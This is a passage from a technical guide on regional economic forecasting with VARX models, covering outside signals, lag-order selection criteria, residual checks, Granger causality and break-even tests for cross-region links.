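Two quarters ahead, the gap depends on how the signal's errors are correlated across quarters. If South's shock also has a variance of 1 and is independent of North's, the regional shocks alone produce an error variance of 1.29. Signal errors add 0.48 to this if they are independent across the two quarters. If the signal's forecast misses by the same amount in both quarters, the effects of 0.3 and 0.17 add together, and the signal errors raise the variance by 0.88 instead.

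The distortion also affects comparisons with a benchmark that doesn't use the signal. Suppose the signal has a total variance of 5 and past regional growth doesn't help to predict it. A model without the signal then has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.09 × 5 = 1.45. The VARX has an MSFE ratio of 1/1.45, or 0.69, when it is evaluated with realised signals. Forecasters don't have those values in advance, so in practice the ratio is 1.36/1.45, or 0.94, and most of the apparent gain disappears.

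When the outside signal is national growth, a model can score well even if the signal has no forecasting value. In the earlier example, where North was a third of an otherwise unrelated nation, knowing this quarter's national growth cuts the variance of North's forecast error from 1 to 0.8, but only because the national figure already includes North's growth.

Using realised signals can also bias the comparison between joint and separate regional models, possibly against the joint one. South's past growth may be useful mainly because it helps predict the national economy. If a test gives both models the actual national figure, the joint model loses this advantage, although a forecaster would have benefited from it. Tests with realised signals are still useful for diagnosis because they separate errors in the regional equations from errors in the signal, but the forecaster should report them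 alongside a test that uses only the information available when the forecast was made.

### Uncertainty measures in the G7

Sengupta, Singh and Chakraborty (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks*, used newspaper-based indices of economic policy uncertainty, geopolitical risk, US stock-market volatility and uncertainty about US monetary policy as outside signals for the G7 countries. Each model forecasts unemployment, inflation, a short-term interest rate, the exchange rate and the oil price over 12 and 24 months. The monthly data run from January 1995 to March 2024.

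Each country has its own model, so there are seven forecasts of the one world oil price, with root mean squared errors over 24 months ranging from about $6 in the French model to $14 in the British one. All the models include the same two US indices, but none uses another country's past unemployment or inflation, so the results can't show whether links between countries improve the forecasts.

The preferred model is a VARX with shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards values chosen in advance. The 14 alternatives were an ordinary VARX, two other statistical models and 11 machine-learning methods. The table compares the preferred model's MSFE with that of the ordinary VARX, both calculated by squaring the published root mean squared errors.

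| Country | Unemployment, 12 months | Unemployment, 24 months | Oil price, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.11 | 1.21 | 0.18 |
| France | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Germany | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Italy | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Japan | 1.94 | 1.34 | 0.12 |
| UK | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| US | 1.35 | Above 1 | 0.28 |

The shrinkage model had smaller oil-price errors everywhere, but larger unemployment errors in Canada, Japan and the US at both horizons. The machine-learning methods mostly forecast unemployment badly. For the US over 12 months, their root errors ranged from 1.38 to 6.17 percentage points, against 0.56 for the ordinary VARX. They forecast interest rates better over 24 months, and one neural network was the most accurate method in five countries.

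These ratios probably come from very few independent forecasts. Sengupta and colleagues describe a rolling design, but their error formula averages over the months of a single forecast path, and they reserved only the last 24 months of data for testing. The shrinkage model's root error for British unemployment was 0.47 over 12 months and 0.22 over 24, which suggests that the particular months mattered more than the horizon. A joint test across the five variables rejected equal accuracy between the shrinkage model and the ordinary VARX in all seven countries at 24 months and in three at 12 months. Errors in neighbouring months of one path tend to be similar, so these tests may overstate the evidence for a difference.

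When future signal values are unknown, the paper proposes using scenarios or auxiliary forecasts, but its main text doesn't specify which produced the point forecasts in the comparison. For the margins of error, the signals repeat their last 24 months, so April 2022 gets the uncertainty of April 2020. This keeps future data out of the test. The assumed path doesn't affect the final bands, because the next step recentres each band on the point forecast and cancels the path's effect. The bands therefore make no allowance for errors in the signals. In the example with North, leaving out that part of the variance would leave a 50 percent band containing only about 44 percent of outcomes.

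It is also unclear how much the uncertainty measures contributed. The search for the best settings chose the tightest shrinkage on their coefficients in 11 of the 14 combinations of country and horizon, which suggests that they had little influence on those forecasts. The comparison doesn't include the same shrinkage model without the measures, which would have shown how much they contributed. The gains over the ordinary VARX seem to come more from shrinkage than from the uncertainty measures.

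### Regional text as a signal

News and business reports are attractive regional signals because they come out quickly. Broekel (2025), in *Feeling the heartbeat of regions*, built an index from the headlines of more than 300 German-language outlets and found that it led regional unemployment by up to four months, with a weaker link to GDP growth. With a lead of that length, a forecaster could use already published index values to forecast several months ahead, but the lead alone doesn't show that the index improves on forecasts made from a region's own past data.

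American researchers have a longer record in the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, which is published eight times a year and summarises what business contacts report in each of the Fed's 12 districts. In *Do Anecdotes Matter?*, Du, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026) scored the text with FinBERT, a language model for financial writing, and compared the scores with annual district GDP growth from 2002 to 2023. After allowing for differences between districts and between years, a score 0.1 higher on a scale from −1 to 1 was associated with about 0.1 percentage points more growth. This is a same-year relationship within the sample, so it does not show whether the scores can forecast growth.

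When the model did not allow for differences between years, the coefficient on the average score of the other 11 districts was 3.1, compared with 1.4 for the district's own score. Du and colleagues interpret this as a spillover. A common driver such as a national recession would produce the same result, because it lowers both growth and sentiment almost everywhere.

The Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* (2025) has a stronger design, though its target is national recessions, not regional growth. The researchers re-estimated their models at each Beige Book release from January 1985 onward, using only the reports published by then. They fitted separate regressions for the previous, current and next months, so the forecasts are direct and don't need future values of the signals. The test isn't perfectly realistic, because FinBERT didn't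 exist in 1985.

District reports gave better forecasts than the Beige Book's national summary. A simple average of the 12 district scores worked best, doing slightly better than estimating a separate weight for each district. For the current month, the average scored 0.96 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. This suggests that regional information can be useful even when estimating a separate coefficient for each region is not. In a VARX that includes the current value and one lag of each signal, the 12 district scores would add 24 coefficients to every equation, while their average would add two.

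The relationship then weakened. After 2021 the model raised three false alarms, in November 2022, late 2023 and April 2025. Before 2021, sentiment improved with GDP growth and worsened with inflation, but since then neither has had a statistically significant effect on it. A regional forecaster who had tested the index only up to 2021 would have had little warning of this, which is a reason to check a text signal's recent errors separately from their long-run average.

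## Choosing how many lags to include

After choosing the regions and the outside signals, the forecaster decides how many past periods of each to include. With $K$ regions and $m$ signals, each extra lag of the regions adds $K^2$ coefficients, and each extra lag of the signals adds $Km$. In the ten-region model with two signals, that is 100 coefficients for a regional lag and 20 for a signal lag.

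Economic theory gives little guidance on how many lags to include, so forecasters usually use the data to choose. They set maximums for $p$ and $s$, fit a model for every pair up to those limits on the same observations, and rank the models with an information criterion. They then check the residuals of the best few models for autocorrelation and compare the out-of-sample forecasts of those that pass.

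### Setting the limits

Estima, the company behind the econometrics program RATS, advises users to include no more than two years of lags in most cases, and fewer with a short dataset. In a large simulation, Ivanov and Kilian (2001), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, capped the lags at 8 for quarterly data and 12 for monthly data. Their systems had at most seven variables. A model of ten regions, with one variable per region and eight quarterly lags, needs 80 coefficients per equation before any exogenous variables are added, which equals the number of observations in 20 years of quarterly data.

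Software defaults can allow too many lags for regional data. The R function documented in Tsay's *VARX Order Specification* tries up to 13 regional lags and 3 signal lags unless the user changes the limits.

Setting the maximum number of lags too high can make the comparison between lag lengths unreliable. Medel and Salgado (2012), in *Does BIC Estimate and Forecast Better than AIC?*, simulated 1,000 series from an autoregression with six lags and used two criteria to select between 1 and 24 lags. BIC, usually the stricter of the two, selected a median of 17 lags with 50 observations and 1 lag with 100. The median was probably so high with 50 observations because a model with nearly as many coefficients as observations fits the sample almost perfectly, so the measure of fit improves faster than the penalty grows. Keeping about three observations per coefficient in each equation is a reasonable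 safeguard. With four regions, two signals and 80 usable quarters, this allows four lags of every variable, or 27 coefficients per equation.

Every model also has to use the same observations. With 84 quarters of data, a model with one lag could use 83 and a model with four lags only 80. If the first few quarters were unusually volatile, the shorter model would look worse just because its sample included them. The forecaster should therefore fit all the candidates to the last 80 quarters. The R function in Quantargo's *VAR Order Specification* uses a common sample in this way for VARs. After choosing a model, the forecaster should re-estimate it on all the data it can use.

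With up to four lags of each kind, and the option of no signals at all, there are 30 models to fit. Least squares is fast enough to fit them all.

### Information criteria for a VARX

Let $q = Kp + m(s+1) + 1$ be the number of coefficients in each equation, and $n = Kq$ the number in the whole model. The four most useful criteria are

$$\text{AIC} = \log|\hat\Sigma_u| + \frac{2n}{T}$$

$$\text{HQ} = \log|\hat\Sigma_u| + \frac{2\log(\log T)\, n}{T}$$

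$$\text{BIC} = \log|\hat\Sigma_u| + \frac{\log(T)\, n}{T}$$

$$\text{AICc} = \log|\hat\Sigma_u| + \frac{2n + K(K+1)}{T - q - K - 1}$$

The forecaster can choose the number of lags using the Akaike, Hannan-Quinn or Bayesian (Schwarz) criterion, or a small-sample version of Akaike's. Each criterion uses natural logarithms to score the candidate models, and the forecaster picks the model with the lowest score. Scores are comparable only within one criterion.

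The first term measures fit. $|\hat\Sigma_u|$ is the determinant of the residual covariance matrix, which summarizes the errors of all the regions in one number. If the errors are uncorrelated across regions, the determinant is the product of their variances. The matrix has to be the sum of the residual products divided by $T$. Some programs divide by $T - q$ instead, which adds a second penalty.

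AIC is designed to choose lag lengths that forecast well. Suppose the true errors in one equation have variance $\sigma^2$. After fitting $q$ coefficients to $T$ observations, the average squared residual is only about $\sigma^2(1 - q/T)$, because least squares fits the coefficients to the sample. The expected squared error on new data is about $\sigma^2(1 + q/T)$, because the coefficients are imprecise. With 9 coefficients and 80 quarters, these are 0.89 and 1.11 times $\sigma^2$. AIC's penalty of 2 per coefficient accounts for both the understated error in the sample and the added error on new data. The penalty is too small when $q$ is large relative to $T$, and AICc corrects for that.

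BIC selects the model that is approximately the most probable given the data, treating all candidates as equally probable beforehand. If the true lag orders are finite and within the limits, the chance that BIC selects them approaches one as the sample grows, a property called consistency. HQ is also consistent, with a penalty that grows about as slowly as consistency allows. AIC is not, because it can choose too many lags even in very large samples. But if the true process has infinitely many lags, which seems more realistic for an economy, large-sample theory favours AIC, because its forecasts become as accurate as those of the best candidate, while BIC's may not.

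### Four regions, two signals and 80 quarters

With $K = 4$ regions, $m = 2$ signals and $T = 80$ observations, another lag of all four regions adds 16 coefficients. It improves the score only if it lowers the log determinant by more than 0.40 under AIC, 0.59 under HQ or 0.88 under BIC. Another lag of both signals adds 8 coefficients, so the required reductions are half as large.

Suppose a second regional lag lowers the log determinant by 0.50. The forecaster would add it under AIC but not under HQ or BIC. The forecaster would also leave it out under AICc if the model starts with one regional lag and only current signals, because the second lag would then have to lower the log determinant by 0.57. That threshold rises with each lag, to 0.74 for the fourth and 0.99 for the sixth, and by then AICc is stricter than BIC.

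The choice of $p$ can depend on $s$, so the forecaster has to choose both together. The table continues the example with invented figures for a second signal lag order. All figures are differences from the model with $p = 1$ and $s = 0$.

| $p$ | $s$ | Log determinant | AIC | AICc | HQ | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 2 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
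| 1 | 1 | −0.35 | **−0.15** | **−0.07** | **−0.05** | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

A forecaster who used AIC to choose $p$ first, with $s$ held at 0, would pick two regional lags. Adding a signal lag would then lower the log determinant by only 0.10, less than the 0.20 needed to offset the penalty, so the search would stop there. In the full comparison, a model with one regional lag and one signal lag scores better than the model with two regional lags and has eight fewer coefficients. The second regional lag looked useful mainly because it captured some of the effect of the missing signal lag.

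The thresholds are easier to judge as a reduction in forecast error. If a new regional lag reduces every region's error variance by the same percentage and leaves the correlations between the errors unchanged, it has to achieve the following reductions with 80 quarters of data:

| Regions | Coefficients added | AIC | HQ | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 4 | 16 | 10% | 14% | 20% |
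| 10 | 100 | 22% | 31% | 42% |
| 20 | 400 | 39% | 52% | 67% |

A second lag rarely reduces the error variance by 42 percent, so BIC will nearly always choose a very short lag length for ten regions. If separate AR models can each have four lags of their own region while the joint model has one lag of every variable, the joint model may forecast less accurately because it lacks the regions' own longer lags, even if the links between regions are useful.

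AIC can favor too many lags. Even a useless lag lowers the log determinant somewhat by chance, and by more when the model already has many coefficients, but the drop needed to justify another lag stays at 0.40. With four regions, two current signals and 80 quarters, a standard approximation puts the chance that a useless lag lowers AIC at about 4 percent for the second lag, 9 percent for the fourth and 34 percent for the eighth.

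### When the true order forecasts worse

In a short sample, the true lag order often doesn't give the best forecasts, so a consistent criterion isn't the obvious choice. Estimating a coefficient adds roughly $1/T$ to the expected squared error, as a share of $\sigma^2$, while leaving out a lag with a small coefficient may add less.

Medel and Salgado simulated a process whose six coefficients fall from 0.09 to 0.04. With 100 observations, estimating all six raises the expected squared error by about 6 percent, while ignoring them and forecasting the average raises it by about 4 percent. At that sample size, even a forecaster who knew the true order would do better not to use it. With 1,000 observations, estimating the coefficients raises the error by only 0.6 percent, and using the true order is clearly better.

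Ivanov and Kilian found the same pattern in larger systems. With 240 months of data, AIC, HQ and BIC all tended to choose too few lags, yet each gave slightly more accurate estimates than the true lag order. AIC and HQ came closer to the true order than BIC and gave more accurate estimates.

### What simulations and forecast tests found

Early evidence favoured BIC. In *Comparison of Criteria for Estimating the Order of a Vector Autoregressive Process*, Lütkepohl (1985) simulated VARs with known lag orders. In samples of the usual size, BIC found the true order most often and gave the smallest mean squared forecast error. Ivanov and Kilian caution that these forecasting results rest on a very small set of stylized models with two or three variables, where an unnecessary lag adds only four or nine coefficients.

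Tests on actual data also favoured short lags. In *The sensitivity of VAR forecasts to alternative lag structures*, Hafer and Sheehan (1989) concluded that VARs with relatively short lags were more accurate on average. Ozcicek and McMillin, who studied VARs with equal and unequal lag lengths, reported that accuracy in Hafer and Sheehan's study varied substantially with the number of lags.

Granger and Jeon (2004), in *Forecasting Performance of Information Criteria with Many Macro Series*, compared autoregressions chosen by AIC and BIC with a fixed four-lag model. Medel and Salgado cite the paper as showing that BIC beats AIC on macroeconomic data at several horizons. An extra lag adds one coefficient to these single-series models but $K^2$ to a multi-region model, so choosing too many lags should do more harm in the multi-region case.

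In their own simulation, Medel and Salgado found no significant difference in forecast accuracy between AIC and BIC with 50, 100 or 1,000 observations. With 5,000, the average size of the errors was about 8 percent smaller under BIC, and they concluded that BIC is better only in long samples. Lag choice can't easily explain that gap, because AIC chose only about eight more lags than BIC on average, and estimating eight unnecessary coefficients from 5,000 observations should raise the squared error by well under 1 percent. They made only one forecast per series at each sample size, so the results are noisy.

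Ivanov and Kilian ran the most extensive simulation, but it evaluated impulse responses rather than forecasts. An impulse response is the path that follows an unexpected shock, such as the fading effect of an extra point of growth in North. They fitted models to data from published studies, treated these as the truth, and generated 5,000 artificial datasets for each of 180 combinations of model, lag order and sample size. The true lag orders were 2, 4 or 6 in the quarterly models and 4 to 10 in the monthly ones.

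For quarterly VARs with 80 observations, the mean squared error of the estimated responses was up to 55 percent lower under BIC than under AIC, and up to 33 percent lower than under HQ. AIC tended to choose far too many lags in these samples. At 120 observations, BIC and HQ were nearly tied and about 12 percent better than AIC. In larger samples, HQ was best. For monthly VARs, AIC was at least as accurate as the other criteria at every sample size from 240 to 600 months, and up to 27 percent better than BIC. For quarterly error-correction models, BIC was the most accurate at every sample size. The published version, *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection For VAR Impulse Response Analysis* (2005), gives the same recommendations.

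Forecasts and impulse responses depend on the same coefficients, so the results matter to a regional forecaster with 80 quarters of data. But Ivanov and Kilian note that the rankings may differ for forecasting. Errors in the coefficients compound in a response four years out, whereas a forecast one quarter ahead uses the coefficients only once.

#### Tests on VARX models

Nicholson and colleagues compared AIC and BIC in actual forecasts from VARX models with up to four lags of both the modelled series and the signals. The forecasts covered roughly 1993 to 2007. The table gives the MSFE as a ratio to that of the sample mean, a forecast that ignores all recent data.

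| Data | AIC, one quarter | BIC, one quarter | AIC, four quarters | BIC, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 US series, 20 signals | 5.02 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 1.16 |
| 40 US series, 128 signals | 1.98 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| 4 Canadian series, 20 US signals | 1.37 | 0.88 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 4 Canadian series, no signals | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

AIC did very badly in the largest systems. With 20 series and 20 signals, a model with four lags of everything has 161 coefficients per equation, but the first forecasts used fewer than 140 quarters of data. The limits on the number of lags were probably too high for AIC to work at all, as they were for BIC in the simulation with 50 observations.

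BIC's results were safer but not especially good. With 40 series and 128 signals, its forecasts were practically identical to the sample mean, and one year ahead it did not beat the mean in any of the tests.

The Canadian test is the closest to a small regional model. Forecast errors under BIC were the same with and without the American signals, because BIC never selected one. It could only include all 20 signals at a given lag or none, and a single lag of all 20 adds 80 coefficients to a four-variable system. With about 190 quarters of data, BIC would include that lag only if it lowered the log determinant of the error covariance matrix by at least 2.2, equivalent to a 42 percent fall in every error variance. The signals did contain some useful information, since methods that can keep some signal coefficients and shrink others forecast slightly better with the signals than without them.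 A forecaster with many candidate signals should therefore cut the list, or average the signals, before choosing $s$.

A more recent VARX simulation looks more favourable to both criteria. Salim and Bozdogan (2022), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting High Dimensional S&P500 Portfolio Using VARX Model*, generated 1,000 datasets from a model with three series, one signal and two lags. With 200 observations, AIC selected the right number of lags 94.3 percent of the time and BIC always did. However, the task was fairly easy because the samples were long for such a small model and $s$ was fixed at its true value of 0. The simulation therefore did not test the joint choice of $p$ and $s$.

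Their application to minute-by-minute share prices had more than 41,000 observations. AIC chose eight lags, the most allowed, BIC chose six, and a criterion that also penalizes correlation among the estimates chose four. The root mean squared errors of the models with four and six lags differed only in the sixth digit. The two extra lags did almost no harm because the sample was so large, but regional forecasters never have that much data.

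For quarterly regional data with around 80 observations, BIC, HQ and AICc seem better starting points than AIC. AIC's choice is still worth keeping as a candidate if it is only a lag or two longer, because most of the evidence against AIC comes from cases where the maximum lag was high relative to the sample size. With 20 or more years of monthly data and only a few regions, longer lags deserve more weight.

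### Signs of too few lags and too many

If the model has too few lags, its residuals will usually be correlated over time. The portmanteau test checks all the regions at once:

$$Q = T^2 \sum_{i=1}^{h} \frac{1}{T-i}\, \text{tr}\left(\hat C_i'\, \hat C_0^{-1} \hat C_i\, \hat C_0^{-1}\right)$$

Here $\hat C_i$ contains the average products of residuals $i$ periods apart, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If there is no autocorrelation, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K^2(h-p)$ degrees of freedom. Ivanov and Kilian set $h$ near the square root of $T$, which gives 9 for 80 quarters. With four regions and one lag, the test has 128 degrees of freedom and rejects the hypothesis of no autocorrelation at the 5 percent level when $Q$ exceeds about 155.

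With so many terms, the test can easily miss a strong pattern in one region, so the forecaster should also look at the individual correlations, especially at lags of one quarter and one year. With 80 observations, a correlation beyond about ±0.22 is unusual, though one of the 16 correlations at each lag will often be that large by chance. The test works better as a check than as a way to choose $p$. When Ivanov and Kilian added lags until it stopped rejecting, the results were clearly worse than those of the best information criterion at every sample size.

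Too few lags can also create a false spillover. Suppose that North's growth depends on its own last two quarters, with a coefficient of 0.3 on the second, and that South's growth closely follows North's a quarter late. South has no effect on North. In a joint model with one lag, South's growth last quarter stands in for North's growth two quarters ago, so most of the 0.3 appears in South's coefficient. The joint model will then forecast North better than an AR model with one lag, although an AR model with two lags would do at least as well. A fair test of regional links therefore needs AR models with enough lags of their own.

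The damage from including too few lags tends to grow with the forecast horizon. Kilian (2001), in *Impulse response analysis in vector autoregressions with unknown lag order*, found that too few lags harm long-run forecasts and impulse responses much more than too many. Models with too few lags often understate how long shocks last, and their margins of error can be too narrow. For a forecaster mainly interested in growth two years ahead, this is a reason to test a longer model even if BIC selects a shorter one.

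If the model has too many lags, the residuals look fine but the coefficients are unstable. The coefficients on the longest lags tend to have large standard errors and implausible signs, and the forecasts change noticeably when one more quarter of data arrives. Errors in real forecasts are also much larger than the residuals. Some gap is normal. With 80 quarters of data, the ratio of the expected squared forecast error to the average squared residual is about 1.25 for 9 coefficients per equation and about 2 for 27. A ratio well above these values suggests a structural break or another problem that removing lags will not fix.

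### Different lags for different series

The number of lags can differ between series. A region's own past usually matters more than its neighbours' past. In one equation of the four-region model, another lag of the region itself adds one coefficient, and under BIC it has to reduce the error variance by about 5 percent to be worth including. Another lag of the other three regions adds three coefficients and has to reduce the variance by about 15 percent. Choosing the two lag lengths separately lets each equation include more lags of its own region without also adding lags of the others.

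Webb (1994), in *Forecasts of Inflation from VAR Models*, chose lags separately for each equation in a VAR of five American series. He tried every combination of own lags and lags of the other variables and kept the one with the lowest BIC. The inflation equation ended up with three lags of inflation and one of each other variable, or 8 coefficients, compared with 31 per equation in a VAR with six lags. He then simulated forecasts from 1977 to 1990, re-estimating the models each quarter.

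The short-lag model forecast output well but was significantly worse at forecasting inflation than a prediction of no change. The six-lag VAR did surprisingly well on inflation. The best long-term inflation forecasts came from a mixed model with six lags in the equations for prices and the money supply and short lags elsewhere. Its other forecasts were only slightly worse. The short-lag inflation equation had failed a test for autocorrelation in its residuals, which was a warning sign. Webb traced much of the inflation forecasting problem to two changes in monetary policy, so the long lags may have helped partly by letting the forecasts adapt to those changes.

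In a multi-region model, this search could choose four own lags for a large region with persistent growth and one for a small, volatile region. Trying one to four own lags, zero to four lags of the other regions and six options for the signals takes 120 regressions per region. The more combinations the forecaster tries, the more likely the best-scoring one is to fit well by luck, so small differences in the score deserve little weight. Least squares can also lose some precision when the equations have different regressors.

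*Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, by Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues, proposes a related method for two series. The method holds the number of own lags fixed and removes lags of the other series one at a time until the fit gets significantly worse. In simulated data with known lags, the paper's methods could find the right number more often than the standard criteria. They are meant to detect whether one series helps predict another, and a detectable link may still be too weak to improve forecasts. But varying only the cross-region lags suits a forecaster who wants to know what those lags add.

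Seasonal lags are another case for leaving gaps. Dummies handle a seasonal pattern that stays the same every year, but if the pattern changes slowly, growth in the same quarter a year ago may still help. Including lags 2, 3 and 4 of all four regions adds 48 coefficients, and AIC favors this only if the log determinant falls by more than 1.20. BIC requires a fall of more than 2.63. Adding only each region's own fourth lag takes 4 coefficients and lowers these thresholds to 0.10 and 0.22. In monthly data, including lags 2 to 12 of all four regions adds 176 coefficients, while including only each region's own twelfth lag adds 4. SAS and similar programs can fit models with some lags missing.

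### Comparing and averaging the survivors

The criteria usually leave two or three serious candidates, such as the pair chosen by BIC and a longer one chosen by AIC. All four criteria judge the model by its fit one period ahead, but if the model is misspecified, the best choice one quarter ahead may not be the best four quarters ahead. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (González-Casasús and Schorfheide, 2025) estimates the expected multi-step forecast error directly, with a formula that is unbiased in large samples even if the VAR is misspecified. A simpler solution is to compare the candidates' out-of-sample errors at the horizon that matters. The forecaster should not report the winner's errors from this comparison as a measure of its accuracy, because choosing the candidate with the smallest errors biases them downward.

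If the candidates perform about equally well, the forecaster can average their forecasts. One way is to weight each model in proportion to $\exp(-T \times \text{score}/2)$. In the example where a second regional lag lowers the log determinant by 0.50, the longer model gets 55 times the weight of the shorter one under AIC, but the shorter model gets more than three million times the weight of the longer one under BIC. Weights this extreme amount to picking a single model, and the choice still depends on the criterion.

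Equal weights avoid the problem. Granger and Jeon used them to average forecasts from three autoregressions, one with its lags chosen by AIC, one by BIC and one with four lags. The gain from averaging is likely to be modest because models that differ only in their lags make similar errors. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, averaging them lowers the MSFE by 2.5 percent and adds no coefficients to estimate.

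## Judging in advance whether other regions can help

Before building a joint model, a forecaster can estimate roughly how much other regions' data could reduce the forecast errors and how much the extra coefficients would increase them. The correlation between the regions, which people usually look at first, is a poor guide to either.

Suppose that growth in North and in South each depends on its own value last quarter, with a coefficient of 0.5, and that the shocks to the two regions have a correlation of 0.9. Their growth rates then also have a correlation of 0.9, and South's growth has a correlation of 0.45 with North's growth one quarter later. Despite these correlations, South's past adds nothing to North's forecast. The 0.45 arises only because South's growth last quarter was correlated with North's growth that quarter, which North's AR model already uses.

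One region can also help forecast another when their growth rates are uncorrelated within the same quarter. Suppose an unpredictable national driver affects South at once and North a quarter later, and each region also has its own independent shock. The driver and the two regional shocks each have a variance of 1. The two growth rates are uncorrelated within any quarter, yet using South's growth last quarter to forecast North's growth lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.5.

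Correlated shocks even reduce the value of a real spillover. In the original example, South's past growth has a coefficient of 0.2 in North's equation, and North's past growth has a coefficient of 0.1 in South's. Without the signal, and with known coefficients and independent shocks of variance 1, adding South to an AR model with one lag cuts North's error variance by 4.6 percent, and adding North cuts South's by 1.4 percent. If the shocks have a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between the growth rates rises from 0.16 to 0.68, but the gains fall to 2.7 and 0.9 percent. When the regions move more closely together, North's own past already contains more of the information that South's past would add.

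### Granger causality

South helps to forecast North only if its past contains information that the rest of the model lacks. Economists call this Granger causality, after Clive Granger, who defined it in 1969. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) notes that Granger compared forecasts based on "all the information available in the universe at time t" with forecasts based on the same information minus the series in question. In practice, a forecaster can use only the variables in the model. In a VARX, South Granger-causes North if any of South's lags has a non-zero coefficient in North's equation, given North's own lags, the outside signals and the other regions' lags.

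The usual test fits North's equation with and without South's lags and checks whether the fit worsens by more than chance would explain. Lütkepohl (2005), in *Estimation of Vector Autoregressive Processes*, applied it to West German investment, income and consumption, using two lags and 73 quarters of data. Dropping income and consumption from the investment equation removes four coefficients. The F statistic, which measures the loss of fit per coefficient, was 1.59, below the threshold of about 2.5 for significance at the 5 percent level, so the data did not show that income and consumption help to predict investment.

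Despite its name, a Granger causality test cannot show that one region affects another. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that treating Granger causality as true causation is the fallacy of assuming that whatever comes first is the cause. In the example with the national driver, South Granger-causes North without having any effect on it, so a government could not help North by stimulating South.

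*VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) reports that individual links can change with the choice of exogenous variables, the other series included and the number of lags. A link from South to North that appears in a two-region model may therefore disappear when the forecaster adds a third region or an oil price.

With three or more regions, testing only one quarter ahead can miss a useful link. Suppose South's growth has a coefficient of 0.3 in the equation for the next quarter's growth in a third region, Centre, and Centre's growth has a coefficient of 0.4 in North's equation. South has no coefficient in North's equation, so it doesn't help forecast North one quarter ahead if the model includes Centre. Two quarters ahead, an extra point of growth in South adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points to North's forecast. Lütkepohl shows that the ordinary test can fail for such indirect effects, because they are products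 of coefficients, and describes a modified version that works.

### Outside signals that do the same job

Much of the information in another region's past may be about a common driver. If an outside signal already measures that driver, the region's past adds less. The table shows North's error variance with known coefficients for the earlier example, in which the driver affects South at once and North a quarter later.

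| Last quarter's signal in North's equation | Without South | With South | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.50 | 25% |
| Driver measured with an error variance of 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 2.8% |
| Driver measured exactly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Even the imperfect signal removes most of South's value. A forecaster who compares a joint VARX with AR models that have no signals could easily mistake a gain from the signals for a gain from the regional links. A fair test of the links therefore includes the same signals in both models.

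Using one national indicator also requires fewer coefficients than using nine other regions, but the indicator has to be available in time. If the statistical office publishes South's growth a month before the national indicator, South's figure may be the best available measure of the driver.

### The break-even calculation

The links also have to pay for their own estimation error. By the approximation behind AIC, a stable regression that forecasts one period ahead with $k$ estimated coefficients and $T$ observations has

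$$\text{MSFE} \approx \sigma^2 \left(1 + \frac{k}{T}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance that would remain if the coefficients were known. Lütkepohl derives the same factor for a whole VAR. In the West German model, with seven coefficients per equation and 73 observations, it is 80/73, so estimation error raises the expected squared error by almost 10 percent.

Suppose a forecaster has 80 quarters of data and wants to predict one region out of ten. The forecaster can use only the region's own last value, add a single weighted average of the other nine regions, or give each of the nine its own coefficient. The last three columns show how much adding the other regions must reduce $\sigma^2$ for the forecasts to be as accurate as the first model's.

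| Regressors | $k$ | $1 + k/T$, 80 quarters | Break-even, 80 quarters | 40 quarters | 240 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and own lag | 2 | 1.025 | | | |
| Constant, own lag and neighbour average | 3 | 1.0375 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Constant and all ten lags | 11 | 1.1375 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 3.6% |

The 9.9 percent comes from 1 − 1.025/1.1375. A neighbour average has a much lower hurdle, but it can capture less because it fixes each region's weight in advance.

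With only two regions, the other region's lag adds one coefficient, so the hurdle with 80 quarters is again 1.2 percent. Adding South's lag to North's equation gives a cut of 4.6 percent when the shocks are independent and 2.7 percent when their correlation is 0.6, so it clears the hurdle in both cases. Adding North's lag to South's equation gives cuts of 1.4 and 0.9 percent, so it barely clears the hurdle in the first case and misses it in the second. The forecaster need not treat both regions the same way, and could include South's lag in North's equation while leaving North's lag out of South's.

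#### Estimating the gain from data

The forecaster doesn't know $\sigma^2$, and the average squared residual understates it. Multiplying each model's average squared residual by $(T+k)/(T-k)$ corrects for this and adds the error from estimating the coefficients. The result is Akaike's final prediction error, which is closely related to AIC. With ten regions and 80 quarters, adding a neighbour average lowers the final prediction error only if it reduces the average squared residual by more than about 2.5 percent. Adding a lag from each of the nine other regions requires a reduction of about 20 percent. For West German investment, Lütkepohl's F statistic of 1.59 implies that dropping income and consumption would lower the estimated MSFE by about 2 percent.

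A test for Granger causality doesn't measure whether including a link will improve the forecast, so it can reject links that are worth having. With 80 quarters of data, a test at the 5 percent level would detect South's link to North only about half the time when the shocks are independent, and about a third of the time when their correlation is 0.6. The link improves the expected forecast in both cases. Testing nine regions one at a time and keeping whichever is significant will also often produce a link by chance. *Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality* (2023) notes that out-of-sample methods are closer to the idea of Granger causality than tests on the estimation sample, so the break-even calculation is best used to decide which links to test out of sample.

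Peña and Sánchez (2007), in *Measuring the Advantages of Multivariate vs. Univariate Forecasts*, developed a more formal way to estimate the gain in precision before building a full joint model. Their estimate approaches the true gain as the sample grows.

#### Where the approximation fails

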